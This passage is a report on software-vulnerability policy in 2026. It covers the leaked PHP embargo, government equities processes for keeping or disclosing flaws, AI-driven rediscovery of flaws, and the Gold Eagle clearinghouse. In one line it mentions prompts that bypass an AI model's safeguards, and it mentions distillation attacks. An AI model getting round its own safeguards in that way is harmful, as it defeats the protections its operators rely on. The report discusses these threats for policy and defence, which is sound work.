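For this reason, everyone who receives a fix early has to wait until an agreed time to release it. Chainguard received the PHP fix in advance so that its customers could update promptly, but published it more than six hours before the agreed time. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised for the added stress but defended the decision, saying attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. Others in the group disputed his evidence, and Lorenc conceded that how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo is a grey area, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, which retells a Politico report.

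The timeline partly supports him. Fastly saw the first exploit kit at 05:11, two and a half hours before Chainguard published, so the early release can't have started the attacks. It may still have helped attackers improve tools that mostly didn't work. PHP had already reserved the right to release the fix sooner if it saw evidence of active exploitation, so there was a way to act on the evidence without making other users wait for the fix.

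### Three days to patch

Recent figures on how soon attacks follow disclosure are rougher than those in the older studies. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told AFP that a demonstration exploit used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach the kits that criminals use, but that hours or days are now typical. In the same interview, carried in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he estimated that attackers ever exploit 5 or 6% of flaws and saw no sign of an increase. He gave no data set to support these estimates.

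The PHP case shows that such figures depend heavily on whether they count attempted or successful attacks. The first known attempt came four days before the fix, and the first confirmed success came about five days after it. CrowdStrike, another security company, attributed the gap to the work of adapting public demonstration code to a target's version of PHP, its application and its supporting software. AI might shorten that work, as it did for Calif and Wiz, but it is not clear whether the attackers used it.

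CISA had already responded to faster attacks in June 2026 by cutting the deadline for fixing serious flaws in federal systems to three days. It added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them and check for intruders, as MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports. The check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The three days ran from the listing rather than from the release of the fix. CISA had urged immediate patching on 21 October, but agencies weren't required to finish until eight days later.

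Many owners can't patch even that fast. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer received regular support. The maintainers published limited repairs for some of these versions, but an owner might have to rebuild PHP from source code, or upgrade an old application so that it would run on a supported version. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for the company. Other owners didn't know that a product they had bought contained PHP. Large firms test updates before installing them, because a faulty one can stop the business. Daniel argued that they no longer have time to test as thoroughly as before.

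Four weeks after the fix, more than half of about 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched, according to figures from the scanning company Censys, cited by Cybernews. The true share is uncertain because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that external scans had falsely alarmed some owners and falsely reassured others. A shorter deadline can make an agency with staff and money put patching first, but it doesn't help owners who have nobody to do the work, such as a parish council whose web designer has retired. Their only quick protection is to take the site offline, which causes little disruption for a brochure site but a lot for a hospital's appointments page.

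### What the embargo achieved

Although the embargo leaked, it was still useful because it gave the maintainers ten weeks to make a difficult repair and gave software distributors time to prepare packages. Cloudflare had filters in place for all its customers, including non-paying ones, about nine hours before the flaws became public. The filters gave only partial protection, but they covered sites whose owners did nothing. As far as OpenAI knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

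But each organisation that joined the preparations added to the risk of a leak. OpenAI has since proposed a procedure in which maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, based on how many others each one protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI has also asked the industry how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

AI makes the problem harder because a hint may now be enough to find a flaw. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Lorenc's account of how Chainguard learned on a Friday only that something was coming in PHP. That night its staff told a frontier model little more than to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same flaw. Lorenc was defending his own conduct, and his staff already had software for running such searches with models. Still, an attacker with similar tools and the same rumour could have found the flaw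 too. Amazon's decoy server recorded the first attack the next day, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had obtained the exploit. It could have come from a leak or from rediscovery. Telling fewer people about a flaw before it is fixed guards against leaks, but only a faster fix helps against rediscovery.

PHP's maintainers handled another flaw differently, warning of it on 23 October before they had a fix (PHP, *News Archive*, 2026). Publishing early gave attackers few targets because few sites had the unusual configuration that an attack required, and site owners could protect themselves fully by turning off one setting. The two flaws behind PHP2Shell had no complete workaround of this kind.

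It is hard to know how much harm the embargo prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the maintainers had published in August. In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee called the episode the most significant victory so far for defenders in the age of AI, while some experts later told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. Few confirmed break-ins could mean that the preparations worked, or that the exploit was too difficult for most attackers.

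PHP also had help that most software will never get, including OpenAI's coordination, Cloudflare's free filters and a public appeal from Japan's prime minister to patch that night. Its small team has still had to sort through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Developers of less well-known software may have no one free to read a valid report when it arrives.

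## Software flaws that governments keep or disclose

The companies that found the PHP flaws wanted PHP's maintainers to fix them. An intelligence agency that finds such a flaw can instead keep it secret and use it to break into a foreign ministry or a terrorist's phone. Everyone else who runs the software stays exposed for as long as the agency keeps quiet. The United States and Britain each use an equities process to decide which flaws to keep secret. The name refers to the interests, or "equities", that different parts of government have in the decision.

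### The American process step by step

The White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process on 15 November 2017. The process was already several years old, but The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the government's first public explanation of how it worked. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that technology experts had been demanding more openness, especially after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools in 2016.

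A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that holds it notifies a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting (keeping) it. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to reach a compromise. If they can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

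The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce, along with the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA runs the secretariat and, as part of the Defense Department's delegation, helps decide on flaws it submitted itself. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally informs the software's maker within seven business days. If the board restricts a flaw, it reviews the decision every year until it releases the flaw or someone else makes it public.

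The government discloses a flaw by default unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. To judge that, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and owners would install the fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and asks whether the government could get the same information another way. It also considers relations with companies and allies. The charter doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

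Some flaws never reach the board. The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners, such as a seller who insists on secrecy or an ally who sets conditions on sharing, and flaws tied to sensitive operations. Agencies list these flaws themselves and report them to the board's chair. The exact definitions are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how large the exemptions are. The terms of a purchase can also keep a flaw from being reviewed. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of an attacker in the San Bernardino shooting, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the tool, not the technical details.

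### The 39 flaws of 2023

A 2019 law requires ODNI to tell Congress's intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. ODNI's report to the committees is classified, but a public appendix is supposed to give the number disclosed and the number since patched.

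When Zero Day published its report, ODNI had released only one appendix, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which is three short paragraphs long. According to the appendix, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The government had therefore kept about a quarter of these flaws for a time before disclosing them.

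The appendix does not say how many flaws agencies kept, so the figure of 39 disclosures is hard to interpret. Disclosure was the default if agencies reviewed 45 flaws that year, but the exception if they reviewed 400. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, had estimated with "moderate confidence" that the NSA held only dozens of flaws, fewer than the hundreds he had expected. He based the estimate on interviews, public documents and budgets.

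Nobody knows how many of the 39 flaws have been fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that figure. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a national security law site, disclosing a flaw is a net loss if it isn't patched, since the agency gives up a source of intelligence and nobody becomes safer. Without the number of patches, neither Congress nor the agencies can tell how often that happens.

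### Britain's version

GCHQ's default is also to disclose flaws. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first, and difficult cases go to an Equity Board that includes other departments. A senior NCSC official usually chairs the board, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. An oversight committee supervises both bodies, and officials review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

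Britain gives independent overseers a clearer role than the American charter does, since staff of the commissioner who supervises the intelligence agencies' use of their powers have sat in on a board meeting. But almost all the people who decide come from the intelligence community, as the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. No company or civil society group has a seat on the board in either country.

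### EternalBlue

Critics of keeping flaws secret usually begin with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It let an attacker run commands on another computer without the owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

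On 12 May, a malicious program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Marcus Hutchins, who in 2026 confirmed the successful attacks on PHP decoy servers, largely stopped WannaCry by registering a web address that the program checked before running. In June, another attack, NotPetya, spread through the same Windows flaw and did more financial damage.

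The WannaCry episode supports one of the critics' points, that an agency that keeps a flaw secret risks having it stolen as well as having someone else discover it. The NSA failed to prevent the theft. The episode is weaker evidence about what disclosure would have achieved, because WannaCry struck two months after the patch. Earlier disclosure would have given owners years to update and would probably have protected many of them, but some hospitals ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported.

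Officials reply that disclosing every flaw would also harm people, though those victims are harder to see. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, as arguing that some flaws let the government watch "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered". *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the British oversight body, gives preventing terrorist attacks and identifying child abusers as examples. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, told Infosecurity Magazine in *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that disclosure can also sometimes make a product's users less safe. That could happen if the maker can't fix the flaw, as with locks that owners must replace by hand.

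In 2016, Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two security consultants who had worked for intelligence agencies, called a set of proposals that included releasing every flaw after a short time "mindbogglingly terrible". The agencies' strongest argument for keeping flaws is that if the NSA disclosed one in a widely used phone, rival foreign services would still keep theirs. But outsiders can't test how much intelligence the kept flaws produce, and the agencies making this argument also decide what the public learns about it.

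### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Much of the dispute depends on how often someone else independently finds a flaw that an agency is keeping. Two 2017 studies of this rediscovery gave very different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws and their exploits. The data came from a private group of exploit developers and went back to 2002. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws had since become public and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a typical stock of flaws in a year. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter survived less than a year and a half.

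In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They counted how often two people reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15 to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year.

The two teams measured different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so their rate leaves out flaws that a foreign intelligence service found and kept secret, and it understates the danger. Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the software's maker. Bounty hunters search the same popular programs with similar tools, so they are likely to find the same easy flaws, while an agency tends to keep difficult ones. That would make their rate too high for an agency's store. But a maker stops receiving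 reports of a flaw once it has fixed it, which lowers their rate.

For a store of 50 flaws, in line with Healey's "dozens", the RAND rate implies about three rediscoveries a year and the other rate eight to ten. Even three would matter if one were as useful to criminals as EternalBlue. The rate also affects how often a board should review the flaws it has kept. At 5.7% a year, an annual review catches most flaws before anyone else publishes them. If the rate rose to 50%, someone else would find half of the flaws before their first review.

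### What AI does to the rate

Several organisations now think that different people are finding the same flaws more often. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the maker has fixed them. The wait will fall to 60 days from February 2027 and to 30 from January 2028. One reason for the change is the growing risk that attackers find the same bug during the wait. Anthropic is cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, it said it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery".

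Neither company published a rate. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two individual cases. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The next month, Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on a serious flaw, but it collapsed within hours because others had independently found and published the same class of flaw. In the PHP case, Calif, OpenAI's staff and Chainguard each used AI to find the same weakness, although Chainguard had a hint.

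Google's bug bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. That count would rise if people sent in many more reports, even if the share of duplicates stayed the same. Many of the flaws Anthropic reported were duplicates of its own other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). This shows that repeated searches with related models converge on the same flaws, but it is weaker evidence about what a rival with a different model would find.

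*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested this more directly by giving ten models the same scanning software and checking whether each could refind real flaws that AI had already discovered. A model got credit only if it identified the exact flaw, not just the right file or type of weakness. Repeated scans found more of the flaws, and spreading the same number of scans across different models found more still, because the models missed partly different flaws. An agency therefore can't assume that a flaw is safe from rediscovery because one rival model missed it, since a rival that runs several models many times has a better chance of finding it.

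A secret flaw could also spread through AI training. A contributor to Openwall's open-source security mailing list (2026) worried that AI companies train on users' prompts and results, which might make a flaw easier for the next user to find, but offered no evidence that this had happened. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, already treats any bug reported with AI as public, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). An agency that used a commercial model to find a flaw would have reason to do the same.

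The most important question for the equities process is whether attackers, as well as honest researchers, are rediscovering flaws. In May, Google linked one criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026). In November, suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to find a flaw in medical-imaging software and take over a university server (The Hacker News, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software*, 2026). But the number of exploited zero-days has risen less than these cases suggest. Attackers exploited an average of 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 8 in 2025, while monthly disclosures of all flaws doubled between January and August (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). These figures come from Google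 and exclude zero-days whose use went undetected.

The chance that a rival finds a flaw a government is keeping secret depends on the share of the program's flaws the rival finds, not the number. If AI could find 1,000 flaws in a program and a rival finds 100 of them at random, the chance that a particular secret flaw is among them is 10%. If the program has 20 such flaws and the rival finds 15, the chance is 75%. AI raises the risk most where software is well searched and few flaws remain, as in the phones and browsers that intelligence agencies most want to enter. Neglected software may have so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, though disclosing a single flaw there also improves safety less.

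### Laws that send flaws to governments first

American and British agencies decide whether to keep or disclose software flaws, mostly ones that they find or buy. The European Union and China also require companies to report flaws to the government.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty began | September 2026 | September 2021 |
| Flaws covered | Those that attackers are already exploiting | Any flaw that a maker learns of in its product |
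| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The European reporting duty is narrower than its deadline suggests. It covers makers of network-connected hardware and software, who need to send only an early warning within 24 hours. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report is due up to 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available, when a detailed description is much less useful to a thief. The duty begins only when attackers already have the flaw, so a report can't make its recipient the only one secretly holding it.

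More than 50 security experts objected to a draft in 2023. They warned that dozens of agencies would gain access to a live list of unpatched flaws, that spies might use it, and that hackers would try to steal it. They asked lawmakers to forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attack. The final law relies more on limiting access. It lets a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries if wider sharing would be risky. Misuse remains a worry because a response team in one country can't easily verify what another country's intelligence service does with a report.

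China's rule creates a more valuable store of flaws because it covers ones that attackers may not have found. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Chinese policy had already begun to treat flaws as an asset before the rule. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council comparison of US and Chinese supplies of zero-days, quotes the head of the security company Qihoo 360 calling vulnerabilities "a national strategic resource" in 2017.

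China has enforced its policy of giving priority to reports made to the government. An Alibaba Cloud engineer found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used across the internet, and told the software's maintainers first. In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not reporting the flaw to it promptly.

In their 2023 report *Sleight of Hand*, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how vulnerability reports can pass from the ministry's database to bodies that work with China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first year. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly tracked a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a government attack, and Chinese hackers were already skilled at finding flaws before 2021.

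Even without such proof, this fear has changed how Microsoft shares information about flaws. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving advance sample exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Chinese security companies and their customers now learn less before a patch is released.

Before Anthropic names a flaw in its disclosure programme, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Governments could similarly give auditors hashes of their records of the flaws they keep secret. This would allow auditors to detect later changes to the records, but it wouldn't prevent theft or show that a decision to keep a flaw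 secret was wise.

### Whether the American process has changed

The government has not published a revision of the 2017 charter to address flaws found by AI. The charter's threshold depends on whether a flaw is new and secret, not on who or what found it, so the existing rules apply to AI-found flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the White House has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check and pass on these flaws. Gold Eagle is separate from the board that decides which flaws agencies may keep secret.

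Under the old timetable, a contested flaw can spend 13 business days in consultation, wait up to a month for the board and take another seven business days to reach the maker. That adds up to roughly eight weeks, longer than Anthropic's new deadline for disclosing a serious flaw to the public. Volume may be a bigger obstacle than this delay. American agencies disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 to open-source projects by 2 November and knew that 629 of them had been patched. If the NSA's own models find flaws at a similar pace, ten departments can't debate each one.

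*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the coming surge in discovered flaws demands changes to the process. Daniel oversaw that process in the Obama White House, which gives the argument some weight. Rapid7 has also called for an update. A board could set rules for whole classes of flaw, such as immediately disclosing anything a commercial model can find, and save its meetings for the few flaws that an agency badly wants to keep. Agencies should also lose less by disclosing a flaw as discovery gets easier, since they could replace it sooner. But Anthropic's figures show that software makers are already far behind on fixes, and disclosing thousands of flaws at once would add to a backlog they can't clear.

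## Sharing AI threat information between agencies and companies

AI tools now report software flaws faster than developers can check them, let alone fix them. On 14 July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to deal with part of the backlog. It collects reports of AI-found flaws from companies and agencies, removes duplicates and tries to get the most dangerous flaws fixed first. Participation is voluntary, so Gold Eagle depends on companies telling the government about flaws that could embarrass them or get them sued.

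### A report's route through Gold Eagle

President Trump's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, and it launched 12 days late. Under Section 2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse should coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same programs, confirm that flaws are real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

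Suppose a regional bank uses an AI model to check a free software library that reads payment files, and the model finds that a malformed file can crash the library. Volunteers maintain the library, and hundreds of other companies use it. The bank could write to the volunteers directly, as most people who find flaws do. If it reports the flaw to Gold Eagle instead, the report enters an intake system that the government built with help from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre.

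Gold Eagle then checks whether it already has a report of the same flaw. Matching the wording is not enough, because a report from another company's model may describe the flaw differently or list a different effect. The useful test is whether one repair would resolve both reports.

Gold Eagle also has to validate the report by confirming that the flaw is real and finding out what an attacker could do with it. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that he needs to see proof before he tells anyone to act. He also said, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, that in a test his team used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a program, into one that let an attacker run commands remotely. The bank's crash might therefore be more serious than it looks.

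If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), as ExecutiveGov explains. VINCE is an existing online platform where finders, makers and coordinators can privately discuss an unpatched flaw. The Carnegie Mellon institute runs it, and analysts at its CERT Coordination Center handle the cases. Gold Eagle is largely a new front end for VINCE. According to Mondaq, CISA still wants people to submit traditional vulnerability reports directly to VINCE.

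Fixing the flaw is now up to the volunteers who maintain the library. Gold Eagle can't order them to fix it, but a White House official said that a team of industry and government engineers would help to sort, rank and fix flaws. If a maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact it. Otherwise a public notice normally accompanies the fix, and the bank and the library's other users can update.

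Some companies may need to know sooner, for example to prepare filters that block an attack. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still working out how to share details of flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The PHP embargo broke three months later, which shows how difficult this is.

### Who runs it and who takes part

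Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, which is unusual for a computer security programme. One reason is that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. CISA contributes its disclosure programme and says it helps run the clearinghouse. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has the least clear role. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, and later announcements describe the Defense Department as a partner but don't specify what its staff do.

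At the launch, officials also had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Neither the order nor the launch announcement explains whether the NSA can see unpatched flaws in the queue, or whether any could enter the equities process. A company would want to know both before reporting a flaw that a spy could use.

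The White House (2026) described the participants only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold) reports that it declined to name them when reporters asked. The White House may have a good reason, since attackers could use a list to choose whose accounts to steal. But the secrecy also means that software maintainers can't find out who might read a report about their code.

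### What sceptics said

Experts were most doubtful about Gold Eagle's task of coordinating scans. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote international standards for handling flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own participants. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting to maintainers directly. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

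Dan Lorenc, the Chainguard chief executive who later defended breaking the PHP embargo, doubted that companies still needed much help with validation, because he thought they had become better at telling real flaws from ones a model had invented. Evidence from the autumn is less encouraging. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic's flaw-finding programme. He analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, 1,654 were duplicates. Volunteer maintainers would benefit if Gold Eagle caught false and duplicate reports first, but it would have to check them better than Anthropic did.

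Even a perfect filter wouldn't get flaws patched. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* in July that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported were patched. By November, on Anthropic's figures, the patched share had doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in the public ledger, fewer than Anthropic counted.

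Gold Eagle's own system may also have too few people. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also disliked the choice of the Treasury, because researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the center and have working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, said the government didn't need to step in and should instead restaff CISA and rebuild the agency's partnerships.

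A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, as European experts warned about the EU's reporting law. A thief who broke into VINCE would learn of flaws in many products at once. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder gained access in November to some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The article doesn't link that breach to Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE, not the Treasury, but a cautious company might still hesitate to send the Treasury its secrets.

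The most widely supported idea was for the government to tell people which flaws matter. Agencies know more than most companies about what foreign spies and criminals are trying to attack. Moussouris objected that no central body can set one order for patching flaws that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The two views are compatible if Gold Eagle reports which flaws attackers are using and leaves owners to check whether their systems are exposed. Gazlay has suggested a similar division, advising agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws known to have been exploited.

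### Results by December

By early December 2026, the government had not published a count of Gold Eagle's reports, cases or fixes. In late October, Gazlay said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI front end to sort them.

Private projects have produced more measurable results. Lightwell, a service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. It has $5 billion in backing and 20,000 engineers, and its early adopters include JPMorganChase, Citi and other large banks. But Lightwell focuses on the needs of Red Hat's business customers, and some of its work is available only to selected customers. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thought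 Gold Eagle could be especially valuable to local governments and other small operators that can't find or assess flaws themselves.

Gold Eagle's cases have to stay private until makers fix the flaws, so the lack of public examples doesn't mean nothing has happened. Totals would be much safer to release than individual cases. Anthropic, for example, publishes how many flaws it has reported and how many have patches, without identifying the unpatched ones. Moussouris had urged the government to measure patching times before and after the launch, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse helped.

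### Why companies stay silent

If the flaw is in the bank's own payment system, a report to Gold Eagle could help other banks with similar systems, but it also creates a dated record that the bank knew of the danger. If criminals steal customers' money before the repair is ready, the customers' lawyers will want that record. The bank bears nearly all the risk of a warning that mostly benefits its competitors.

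*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) also reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose banks to regulators or lawsuits. A national bank that reports to Gold Eagle is dealing with the Treasury, which includes the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. At the end of July, the government had not said what confidentiality rules would apply or whether regulators could use the information, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

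Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, wanted the law to protect companies that report their own security problems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, he cited SolarWinds as an example of the risk of disclosure. Russian spies used the company's software to enter US government networks in 2020. The US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors about its defences, and dropped the case two years later.

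Competition law can also discourage companies from sharing information with each other. If five banks discuss weaknesses in a supplier's software and all stop buying it, the supplier may accuse them of an illegal boycott. Even without a lawsuit, disclosing a flaw can hurt a company's reputation, because customers who hear about it may switch to a competitor that has the same flaw but hasn't disclosed it.

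### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress tried to remove some of these obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Under the law, an indicator can be an attacker's internet address, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects or blocks an attack. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

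| Worry | What the law provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Protection from liability for sharing by the law's rules | Claims over the flaw or the break-in itself |
| Competition law | An exemption for exchanging threat information | Agreements on prices or boycotts |
| Regulators | A ban on using shared indicators to punish lawful activity | Action based on facts learned in another way |
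| Reputation | An exemption from public records requests | Leaks, and the eventual public notice |

A company that shares information with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to get the liability protection. CISA's part in Gold Eagle could therefore matter legally as well as technically. Mondaq advised companies to consult lawyers if they were unsure whether the law covered everything they would do through the clearinghouse, and suggested that contracts might fill the gaps.

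It is also unclear how well the law's definitions fit AI threats. A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards could count as a method of defeating a security control, but Congress wrote that language before such models existed, so a company would be relying on its lawyers' interpretation. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share threat intelligence, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, which involve collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it.

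The law and its protections expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them in a funding bill that November. That extension ran out at the end of January 2026, and the law briefly lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main opponent of a long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

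The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the law until 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that provision. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader began the procedure for a large package that might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). The final text wasn't yet public, and the law was days from its next expiry.

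People disagree about how much damage another lapse would do. A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. But Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing since the law lost its long-term authorization, though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Both could be right, because companies that have shared information for years have contracts, habits and colleagues they trust, while Gold Eagle has to persuade companies that have never reported to it. The official also had a reason to stress the danger, because he was asking Congress to renew the law.

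### Channels for attacks on AI systems

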